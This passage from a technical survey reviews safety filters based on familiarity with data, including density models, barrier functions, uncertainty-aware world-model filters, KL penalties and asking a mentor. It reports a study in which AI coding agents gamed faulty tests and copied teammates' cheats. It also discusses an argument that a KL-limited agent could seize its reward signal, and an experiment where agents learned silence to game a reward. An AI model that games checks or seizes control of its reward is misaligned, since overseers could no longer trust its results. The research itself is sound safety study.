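A planner could instead check the density at every step of a longer plan. Kang and colleagues construct a case where this fails for any planning horizon H, even if the planner knows the dynamics and densities perfectly. An agent starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers and earns more reward the further right it steps. In the data, some paths go left from 0 to −H and stay there. Others go right from 0 to H, where the next action is one of K chosen at random.

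With H = 10 and K = 100, every recorded step along the line has a density of 1/22, or about .045, and so does staying put at −10. Each of the hundred actions recorded at 10 has a density of only 1/2,200. For a planner with a threshold of .045 that looks ten steps ahead, ten steps to the right all pass and earn the most reward, so it takes the first one. After that, the data contain no steps back to the left, and every action at 10 is below the threshold. A planner that looked eleven steps ahead would avoid this trap but would fail on a longer line. The LDM rules out the first step to the right because the agent can stay at a density of .045 forever only on the left.

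#### Errors in a learned LDM

In practice a program has to learn G from samples, and Kang notes that the learned G can itself fail on unfamiliar inputs. Taking the action with the lowest G makes this worse, since some values are low only by mistake. Kang and colleagues therefore add a training term that raises G for actions outside the data. They also bound the average error after n updates, weighted by data density, by

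R·ε/(1 − γ) + γⁿ·M,

where ε is the largest average fitting error in any update and M is the largest initial gap between −log P and the correct solution.

R, the system's recoverability, is defined as the largest factor by which density can rise along any path. It is small if an agent that has strayed into a rare region cannot return to a dense one. In the six-state system, the largest rise is from E (.049) to D (.10), so R is about 2. The proof, however, uses R to limit the factor by which density can fall. From B (.25) the agent can reach F (.001), a fall by a factor of 250. The proof as written needs this larger number, which makes the bound weak for systems where a few wrong moves lead from the densest region to the rarest.

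#### Hopper, lunar lander and glucose control

Kang and colleagues tested learned LDMs on three simulated tasks. A one-legged hopper had to reach a target position, a lunar lander had to touch down on a chosen pad, and a controller had to give insulin to keep a patient's blood glucose near a set level. For each task, they trained a dynamics model on 1 to 8.5 million recorded transitions. A planner then used this model to choose actions under an LDM constraint, a density constraint, a limit on the variance among five models, or no constraint.

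Without a constraint, the planner rarely succeeded. Density and ensemble constraints improved the results, and the LDM earned the most reward on all three tasks when each method used its best threshold. When the threshold was too strict, the hopper stood still.

Two details of the set-up limit what these results prove. The planner looked only one step ahead, the setting in which a plain density check is weakest. On the hopper and the lander, the researchers also assigned very low densities by hand to the points where a run had ended early, so the LDM received some information about failure. They used the failure rate as a proxy for how often the agent left familiar states, reasoning that most of the data came from states without failures. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) has since used LDMs to help filter simulated trajectories for agents that learn safe behaviour from a fixed data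 set.

### Barrier functions from safe demonstrations

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) pursue the same aim in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* for robots that work from camera images. Their method needs only recordings of safe behaviour. To create negative examples, it trains a model to imitate the demonstrator, samples actions the demonstrator would be unlikely to take, and predicts where each would lead one step later. A neural network then learns a function that is positive on the recorded states and negative on the predicted ones. The training also encourages the function to satisfy the control barrier condition for the recorded actions. As the robot runs, the filter uses this function like any other control barrier function.

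Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations. In one, a round robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle. In the other, a car whose controller only drove straight ahead had to get round the corners of a corridor. They had 5,000 short recordings for the room and 450 for the corridor. One comparison filter tested closeness to a trusted policy by allowing only actions to which a model of the demonstrator assigned a high enough likelihood. Another limited the variance of an ensemble. In the table, "collision" is the share of time in collision or, for the room, outside its limits, and "intervention" measures how much the filter changed the controller's actions.

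| Filter | Room: collision | Room: intervention | Corridor: collision | Corridor: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Closeness to demonstrator, strictest threshold | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Ensemble variance, best threshold | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The barrier function allowed fewer collisions than the closeness filter and interfered less. The comparison is not quite even, because the two methods it was compared with tried 200 random actions at each step and, if none passed, let the original action through. But the closeness filter also had an advantage, because it received the true state of the system while the barrier function had only images.

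Unlike an exact LDM, the barrier function does not guarantee that the agent can stay in the set it defines, because training checks the conditions only at individual data points. The method also assumes that no recording contains a state from which failure was already unavoidable.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

The latent safety filter that kept the sweets in their bag learned its value function from a world model's simulations, so errors in the simulations carried over into its safety estimates. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this problem with a simulated car. None of the training data showed the car entering a forbidden rectangle. When the world model predicted a drive into it, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere, so a value function learned from such predictions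 rates the drive as safe.

Their filter, UNISafe, adds unfamiliar transitions to the failure set. Five or ten networks each predict the next latent state and how random it is. The unfamiliarity u is the spread of all the predictions taken together minus the average spread within each one. The subtraction removes ordinary randomness, which more data would not reduce, and leaves the disagreement that comes from a lack of data. The margin becomes

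min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where z is the latent state, ℓ is the margin learned from known failures, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. With this margin, the discounted safety equation treats a move into the unknown like a collision. The filter therefore steers away from states that lead inevitably to either. In an extended version, the robot halts if even the fallback's action is too uncertain.

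Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε with held-out recordings. In their simulations, there is at least a 95% chance that 95% or more of the transitions in a new recording of the same kind fall below ε. This limits false alarms, but because the researchers had no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions, it does not limit how many of them the filter misses.

The new term helps most when the data contain few failures. Seo and colleagues tested this with a car that had to avoid a round obstacle, combining 1,000 careful drives with a varying number of random ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states. With no random drives, the older filter scored 50%, no better than chance, and UNISafe scored 84%. With 500 random drives, both scored 97%.

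When the training data contained no failures, the car stayed safe in 97% of test runs with UNISafe's measure of familiarity, 94% with plain ensemble variance, 77% with the density of latent state and action together, and 64% with the density of the latent state alone. State density does badly because a wrong prediction can land on a familiar state, as in the predicted jump out of the rectangle. A filter inside a world model therefore has to check whether both the step and the state it leads to are familiar.

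In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Density measure | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Plain ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |
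| UNISafe's measure | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Plain ensemble variance led to slightly fewer failures than UNISafe's own measure, but it left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. Adding an uncertainty penalty to the task policy's reward did not remove the need for a filter. A policy trained this way failed in 63% of runs, and UNISafe cut this to 26% but left a third of the runs unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real Jenga tower by replaying 50 sequences of actions that had toppled it. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the older filter. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adopts UNISafe's margin and adds a learned disturbance, so that the filter also accounts for unfavourable but plausible outcomes.

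### When the models agree and are wrong

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even for a familiar transition. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tests how well disagreement tracks error in one family of world models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.68 for actions typical of the task but 0.03 for random actions, which is too low to show a link. Disagreement was therefore informative near the training data but nearly useless far from it, where detecting errors matters most for a filter.

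Long simulations can also hide errors. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes earlier research in which simulated trajectories drifted towards states that the data covered well. As they drifted, the disagreement shrank, even though the simulation was moving further from what would really have happened.

The filter in *When World Models Lie* measures the world model's prediction error directly. After each action, it computes the latent state from the new camera image and compares it with the state the world model predicted. It sets a radius based on the errors so far, then evaluates the next action by the lowest safety value within that radius of the predicted next state. The radius stays small while predictions are accurate, so the filter rarely intervenes, but it grows after a large error, which makes the filter intervene earlier.

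The radius at step t is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past errors, up to a cap that the researchers derive from calibration recordings. After each step, the filter updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the share of steps on which the error may exceed the radius, errₜ is 1 if it just did so and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A theorem limits how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated robot arm, the limit over T steps is 30% plus 17/T, with a probability of at least 95%. In a run of 100 steps, that allows large errors on 47% of them. The theorem counts prediction errors rather than accidents. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene.

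The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In one, a simulated car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, because the networks all made the same mistake. The measured prediction error, however, rose sharply as the car entered the patch, and the adaptive filter steered the car clear of the obstacle in time.

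A simulated arm then had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. Under normal conditions, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures. When the researchers delayed the camera images or changed the length of the model's time steps, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified its situation as unfamiliar and stalled. Under these changes, the adaptive filter completed more tasks than any other method.

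The last test used a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Across 480 runs, the researchers replayed recorded successes and failures with each filter in place. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the adaptive filter both prevented many of the failures. When the images were ten steps old, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter. UNISafe responded too weakly, probably because old images still look familiar.

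This filter becomes more cautious only after a prediction has gone wrong. That was soon enough on the slippery patch, because the car was still some distance from the obstacle, but it would be too late for an action whose first unexpected result is the failure itself.

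## When familiar states are themselves hazardous

Premise 3 was that familiarity can stand in for a list of harms. It requires familiar states to be safe, and that can fail in four ways:

1. The data contain failures, so failing is familiar.
2. The world has changed since engineers recorded the data, and a state that used to be safe is now dangerous.
3. Every step is familiar, but the steps add up to something harmful.
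4. The measure of familiarity gives a high score to behaviour that the data never contained.

Only the last of these is an error in the measure. In the other cases, the agent can fail even when the measure is accurate.

### Data that contain failures

In the six-state system, C leads to B or D, and both D and E end in the failure state F. F was the rarest state in the earlier data. Suppose the data now come from an agent that failed often, so that F is the most common state.

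| State | Viable | Earlier density | New density | New LDM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | .40 | .20 | .20 |
| B | yes | .25 | .12 | .12 |
| C | yes | .20 | .13 | .13 |
| D | no | .10 | .20 | .20 |
| E | no | .049 | .05 | .05 |
| F | no | .001 | .30 | .30 |

The LDM score, the lowest density on the most familiar path from a state, is now at least .05 everywhere. With the earlier threshold of .05, the LDM therefore admits all six states, including F. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because F has the highest score. At .15 the LDM admits A, D and F but excludes B and C, which are viable.

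A fallback that seeks familiarity makes matters worse. At C it compares B (.12) with D (.20), moves to D, and is in F one step later. If the threshold lies between .12 and .13, the filter admits C, blocks the safe move to B and permits only the fatal move to D. The LDM theorem still holds throughout, but the agent stays at a high density forever by remaining in F.

Kang and colleagues could use the failure rate as a proxy for leaving familiar states only because most of their data came from non-failing states. Their experiments therefore cannot test the case where familiar states are hazardous. With data like those in the table, an agent could stay in the densest region and fail every time, so its failure rate would no longer indicate how far it had strayed from the data.

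Such data are not unusual. In safe offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything out. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem with recordings that include both safe and unsafe runs. Expert demonstrations can break the rules too. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) gives the example of a human driver who sometimes speeds or drifts out of the lane.

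AI agents that work from a shared record could also produce such data themselves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and was told not to write code just to satisfy the tests. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams where agents could read their teammates' submissions, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

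Vaid did not study familiarity constraints, so the link to them is an inference. If developers fitted a density model to such a record, cheating would soon count as familiar and the constraint would permit it. A plain density model also ignores verdicts, so rejected cheats would add as much to familiarity as accepted ones. Verdicts did not reliably deter the agents either, since 34% cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case.

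It is uncertain how far such a habit would persist. One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set has lasting effects.

### A world that has changed

A state's density is based on past data, so it can stay high after the state becomes hazardous. In the earlier six-state example, if an obstacle now stands at A, entering A is a failure, but A still has the highest density, .40. The agent could stay safe by moving back and forth between B and C, but a fallback that moves toward familiar states would take it from B to A. If the engineers add the new runs to the data, every collision makes A more familiar.

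An LDM works better if the obstacle is elsewhere and only the dynamics have changed. Suppose A is still harmless but now leads to F. Once someone updates the dynamics model, A's score falls from .40 to .001, which is the density of F, and the LDM rules A out. Without the update, the score stays at .40.

Even when the environment stays the same, demonstrations can also mislead a robot whose body differs from the expert's. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* points out that a movement that is safe for the expert may be unsafe for a robot with a different shape, motors or dynamics.

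### Familiar steps that add up to harm

An LDM scores each step separately. A program might pay a company's invoices from an account holding $50,000. Payments of $500 fill its records, so each one is familiar, but a hundred of them in one afternoon empty the account. An LDM can prevent this if the state includes the balance, because very low balances are rare in the data and the agent has to stop before it reaches them. Without the balance, the LDM can't distinguish the hundredth payment from the first.

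The obvious remedy is to include everything relevant in the state. Kang and colleagues also extend LDMs to systems the agent only partly observes, but the guarantee then has an additional error term. Another option is to treat the whole history as the state and measure how familiar the sequence is, but a threshold on whole sequences would refuse almost everything, because nearly all long sequences are rare. If an agent chooses at random among ten equally likely actions, any particular sequence of ten has a probability of one in ten billion, whether it is harmful or not.

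### Novel behaviour that scores as familiar

The filter that measured only the density of the latent state had this weakness. In Seo and colleagues' car experiment without recorded failures, it correctly classified 99% of safe states but only 56% of unsafe ones.

Language models face a related problem. Developers first train a base model to predict human text. They then train it further by reinforcement learning and commonly penalise it for departing from the base model. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence,

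KL(π‖β) = the average, over actions a chosen by π, of log( π(a) / β(a) ),

where π is the new policy and β is the base model. If π always takes an action to which β gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, that choice costs log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An action that β never takes would cost an infinite amount, so a finite limit on the divergence rules it out completely.

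Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this protection is unreliable because the base model only imitates the people the developers trust. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, but the imitator, which cannot rule out a press, gives one a probability of 1%. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator, and the person's divergence from the imitator is only about .01, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

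#### The argument from simple behaviours

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that could describe the trusted person, the demonstrator. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. The argument has four steps:

1. For every program that describes the demonstrator, there is a longer one that behaves identically until some event E happens and then pursues near-maximal reward. Call the additional length Δ bits. It is small if short programs can recognise E and compute the reward.
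2. If E has never happened, the data fit both programs equally well. The longer one therefore keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one.
3. When E happens, an agent can start to behave like the longer program. The switch costs it at most about Δ bits of KL divergence.
4. Each further step of this kind is evidence for the longer program, so the imitator comes to expect the behaviour, and carrying on costs the agent very little.

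The bound on the penalty doesn't depend on how long the agent continues or on what the demonstrator would actually do. More training data barely helps. Simple events stop being unprecedented once they appear in the data, but the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented conditions on the road despite enormous data sets.

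The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is plausible for a capable agent whose reward differs from what its designers want, because its surest way to get high reward may be to take control of the reward signal.

They also show that total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, would work worse than the KL divergence as a limit. With total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the base policy copies the demonstrator perfectly.

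#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using Mixtral-8x7B, a language model close to the state of the art at the time, as the base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model wrote the student's lines. The agent's reward was a program's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. Over a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text), the agent's total divergence from the base model could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

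The agents learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get an empty reply, which the program rates as neutral and which earns half the maximum reward. The agents used most of their KL budget on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence. A budget of 20 nats was also enough for them to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agents in 85%.

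A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. So the agents were probably more than 10 nats away from real human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitated it. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, so a low average divergence per token is little reassurance.

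The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple, non-human pattern while incurring a modest penalty. It used one model, one reward and only six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. Cohen and colleagues also say that it does not test one step in the argument, that high-reward behaviour is simple because it is optimal, since silence is simple whether or not it is optimal.

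An LDM limits each step instead of the total, so it would block a single very improbable step that a total budget allows. But the agent may be able to get round this limit too. If it can reach the new behaviour through twenty steps that each have a probability of one half, every step passes a threshold of .05, although the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a million.

#### A pessimistic imitator

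Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator so that the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" becomes "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The new imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of .2, .01 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and no finite KL budget permits it. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent doesn't act and should ask a mentor, a trusted person who can tell it what to do.

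If the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A KL limit measured against the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit measured against the demonstrator. The set of hypotheses can be made large enough to keep the true one forever with any chosen probability below 1. Cohen and others proved earlier that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero over time.

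Cohen and colleagues could not test the rule, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator. They mention ensembles as a possible step but hesitate to recommend them where catastrophes are possible, since an ensemble may omit the hypothesis that matters. The rule also protects only against things that the demonstrators never do, so the agent may cheat if they do.

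Two later papers are relevant to parts of the argument, although neither tests this imitator. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a KL penalty must be weak if the policy is to improve substantially on the base model, and that a weak penalty permits large deviations. It studies the harm that occurs when good answers become extremely improbable before the penalty pulls the policy back. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead. A KL penalty greatly improved the policy trained on an ordinary learned reward, but the policy trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty. This is some evidence that pessimism can replace a familiarity constraint, but it concerns the reward and not the imitation of a trusted person.

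### Removing failures from the data

If failures in the data are the problem, engineers can try deleting every recording of F from the second set of densities. The remaining shares are then about .29 each for A and D, .19 for C, .17 for B and .07 for E. A one-step density check with a threshold of .05 still admits D and E. The LDM gives both a score of 0 because they lead to F, which is no longer in the data. It admits exactly A, B and C, the viable set.

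Looking ahead has a clear advantage here, because the engineers had to recognise only the failure and could then calculate which states were unrecoverable. But familiarity was meant to replace knowledge of what counts as failure, and the engineers still needed that knowledge. Premise 3 therefore fails as a general substitute for premise 1. A familiarity constraint can extend a list of known harms to situations that nobody has tried, but the list must already be complete enough to clean the data.

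Training a filter only on safe data is often not enough to prevent failures. Seo and colleagues trained one version of their filter only on successful runs of the robot arm pulling a block out of a stack, so every failure counted as unfamiliar. The robot still failed in 28% of test runs, compared with 20% when the filter used both labels and unfamiliarity. But the filter that used both overrode the robot on 38% of steps, compared with 14% for the version trained only on successful runs.

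### Demonstrations that cross obstacles

Deleting failures doesn't help when the recorded behavior was safe at the time but the world has since changed. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studies a small robot car that learns from recordings of an expert's positions. Parts of the recorded paths run through places where walls now stand.

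The car practises in simulation among walls that change position. While it practises, a neural network learns a barrier function h and rates a move from state s to state s′ by

q(s, s′) = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This is a step-by-step version of the control barrier condition: q is non-negative if h doesn't fall too fast. Training raises q on the expert's moves and lowers it on the car's own, and the car learns to make moves that score well.

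In a simulated maze with a new wall across the middle, the learned barrier marked the area around the wall as unsafe even where the expert's paths crossed it. The three methods tested had no collisions when they used a barrier. Without it, one method still had none, and the other two collided in 12% and 21% of runs. Vishwakarma and colleagues then tested two of the methods on a real car, with 20 trials for each version.

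| Method on the real car | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, which learns a policy directly | 0 | 10 |
| GAIL with the barrier | 1 | 0 |
| MPAIL, which plans ahead | 0 | 6 |
| MPAIL with the barrier | 13 | 0 |

These results show that a robot can learn from demonstrations without treating every place they pass through as safe. But the correction came from practice among walls, so the method needs a simulator that contains the new kind of hazard. It also assumes that all expert data are safe and all of the learner's data unsafe, so it offers no protection against an expert who moves dangerously. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that the barrier can become too conservative if the expert shows only a few of the safe strategies.

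### Requiring both familiarity and safety

The most direct repair is to impose both constraints. In Keswani and colleagues' formulation, a policy in a viable state should maximise reward while avoiding violations and staying close to the recorded behaviour. In states where a violation is no longer avoidable, it should keep the violation small while still staying close to the data. Their method, FOCAL, ignores recorded actions that it classifies as unsafe in a viable state, such as the move from C to D. In tests on recorded data from simulated tasks, it met the limit on violations in every task. *Geometric Control of Out-of-Distribution Shift in Safe Offline RL* also combines a limit on departures from the data with information about which states are viable, and reports low violation rates.

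*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures the effect of the safety check. On eight simulated tasks, a policy that only imitated recordings with high reward and low cost earned the most reward, but its average cost was close to the limit. When a learned viability check could veto the policy's actions, the average cost fell well below the limit.

#### Why two separate checks are not enough

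Let V_safe be the viable set for avoiding the listed failures, V_fam the viable set for staying in familiar states, and V_both the viable set for doing both at once. Every state in V_both is also in V_safe and V_fam, because a course that meets both constraints meets each of them, but a state can be in both V_safe and V_fam without being in V_both.

For a proof, suppose a familiar state x is not a failure and has exactly two exits. One leads to y, an unfamiliar state where the agent can stay safely forever. The other leads to z, a familiar failure state where the agent can also stay forever. Then x is in V_safe because of y and in V_fam because of z. But after one step the agent is in y or z and has broken one of the constraints, so x is not in V_both. V_both is therefore smaller than the overlap of V_safe and V_fam.

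C is such a state under the second set of densities if the threshold is .125. Its safe exit, B, is slightly too rare, and its familiar exit, D, leads to F.

| Set | States |
|---|---|
| V_safe | A, B, C |
| V_fam | A, C, D, F |
| Overlap of the two | A, C |
| V_both | A |

Two filters that check the constraints separately would both allow C, but each move out of C would pass one filter and fail the other. Engineers avoid this by combining the constraints before they compute the viable set, as UNISafe does by taking the smaller of the two margins at each step. A filter built this way keeps the agent from entering C. If the agent is already there, it must violate one constraint, and B is the better choice because D makes failure certain.

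Merging the constraints cannot supply a familiar safe exit where the data contain none. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves a matching result: in systems without randomness, the method keeps only viable states if its estimation errors are small enough. Under the same condition, it also keeps every group of states in which the recorded behaviour had at least some minimum probability of taking a safe step that stayed in the group. It recovers the full viable set if the whole set qualifies as such a group, meaning every viable state has a familiar safe exit.

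The experiments also varied how familiar a safe exit had to be. In a task where a simulated drone flies in circles, raising the required probability from .005 to .2 substantially reduced safety violations but lowered the reward. At .3, violations rose again and the reward fell further.

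## Unknown consequences and mistakes that cannot be undone

Premise 2 was that the agent or its overseer knows the consequences of actions well enough to tell which states are recoverable. A driver who doesn't know how strong the brakes are can't find the edge of the viable set by crossing it, because the car would then hit the wall. But the driver can safely brake once at 200 metres from the wall, measure the deceleration and use a known formula to calculate the stopping distance for every speed from that one test. Without such a formula, an agent needs another way to tell which states are recoverable.

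### What a learner has to try

In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani and colleagues ask how much of the boundary a learner must get right. They assume a fixed task policy and a filter that replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that the learned constraint allows. Many errors in the constraint then have no effect, and those that matter lie in the critical set. This set contains the non-viable actions, taken from viable states, that are at least as close to the proposed action as the nearest viable one. If the constraint allows the nearest viable actions, the filter works perfectly if and only if the constraint excludes the whole critical set.

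Suppose the car is at 59 metres and travelling at 20 m/s, the filter acts once a second, and the driver wants to hold the speed steady. Braking at about 0.22 m/s² is just enough to stay viable, so the critical set here contains only braking and acceleration below that rate. If the constraint wrongly allowed the driver to accelerate at 2 m/s², no harm would follow, because the filter would never select that action.

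A learner can follow its task policy and correct the constraint wherever that policy leads to failure. Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated hovering ship. After 20 runs, 196 samples and four failures, the filtered actions differed from the ideal ones by an average of 2% of the action range, although the learned constraint excluded 43% of the viable state-action pairs. When the task policy picked actions at random, the constraint had to rule out every fatal action, so the learner had to map almost the whole viable set.

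Four failures do little harm in a simulation that restarts after each one. The theorem narrows what the learner has to know, but the learner still gained that knowledge partly by failing. Massiani and colleagues note that the critical set moves when the task policy changes, so an agent that takes on new tasks encounters new parts of the boundary.

### Practising inside a learned model

A learner can make most of its mistakes in a simulation built from its own data, as Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, propose. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, starts from a failure set and some initial recordings and repeats four steps:

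1. It trains an ensemble of dynamics models and marks the state-action pairs where little of the uncertainty comes from a lack of data.
2. It trains a safety filter inside the learned model, with both failures and uncertain pairs forbidden.
3. It trains the task policy behind this filter, partly in the model and partly in the real environment.
4. It adds the new real data to the recordings. The certain region grows, and the next filter can permit more.

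The second step resembles UNISafe's margin, but the forbidden region shrinks as the agent learns. In one simulated task, a cart balancing a pole had to reach a goal at the limit of what the constraints allowed, far from the initial data. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On this task and a simulated walker, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than three rival methods. It earned at least as much reward as the two rivals with safety mechanisms, but less than the rival without one.

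The failure counts exclude any failures in the initial data. On the walker, which has 17 state variables, the reward levelled off, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that their method does not expand the certain region efficiently in high dimensions. Each expansion also relies on the ensemble's predictions just beyond the data, where all its models can make the same mistake. One failure per training run is a good result for a simulated cart, which can be restarted, but not for an agent working where nobody can restart it.

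### Why learning theory assumes recoverable mistakes

Theorists measure a learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than a reference policy, usually the best one, would have earned. They usually want regret to grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that makes this impossible, because an agent that enters it keeps falling behind the reference policy for as long as it runs. An unrecoverable state is a trap if failure ends all reward.

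No algorithm can avoid every trap without help, as an example with two small worlds shows. In the first world, action a gives a reward of 1 each time, and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in before its first choice, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

Most proofs about learning agents set aside the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that it returns to the start after each episode. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, an agent that has irreversibly damaged itself performs perfectly, because no policy could do better from that state. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general environments eventually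 enter every trap they encounter.

Even this lenient standard leads to ruin, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment yields almost maximal reward forever. It then runs as follows:

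1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times, although the opportunity keeps recurring.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but pays maximal reward forever after one more try.
3. An agent that must do well in every computable environment can't ignore this one, so it has to keep trying everything.
4. If one of these courses has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent eventually destroys itself with probability 1.

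The agent avoids destruction only if the opportunity for it disappears. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself. As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing out.

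The theorem applies to agents that have unlimited time and rule out no computable world in advance. An agent with a more modest aim can stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of ½, while a second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. The agent initially assigns a probability of ½ to that time never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action still gives no reward at step 100, the probability that it ever will has fallen to 1 in 103, and another try is no longer worth the lost reward. Such an agent doesn't have to try everything, but it may miss something valuable.

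### Asking a mentor

Kosoy's remedy is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand any decision to an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least some small chance of choosing the best long-term action. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it delegates the decision, watches what the advisor does and updates its beliefs.

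This check is a way of staying close to a trusted policy, but it only tests whether the advisor ever takes the action. The agent can therefore always choose a good action that the advisor chooses only occasionally. Kosoy proves that when the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on delegations rises only tenfold and the bound on average loss falls to a tenth. The proof requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the true hypothesis must be one of those hypotheses. The agent also drops very improbable hypotheses, so it has a small chance of discarding the true one and entering a trap.

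#### Survival as a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without the finite list. In each of T rounds, their agent sees an input xₜ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action that the mentor's policy πᵐ would take. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of surviving all rounds, and the regret is

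R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where yₜ is the agent's choice. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

An agent that makes √T mistakes in T rounds has a low average loss when T is large, but that is not enough if each mistake carries a 10% risk of catastrophe.

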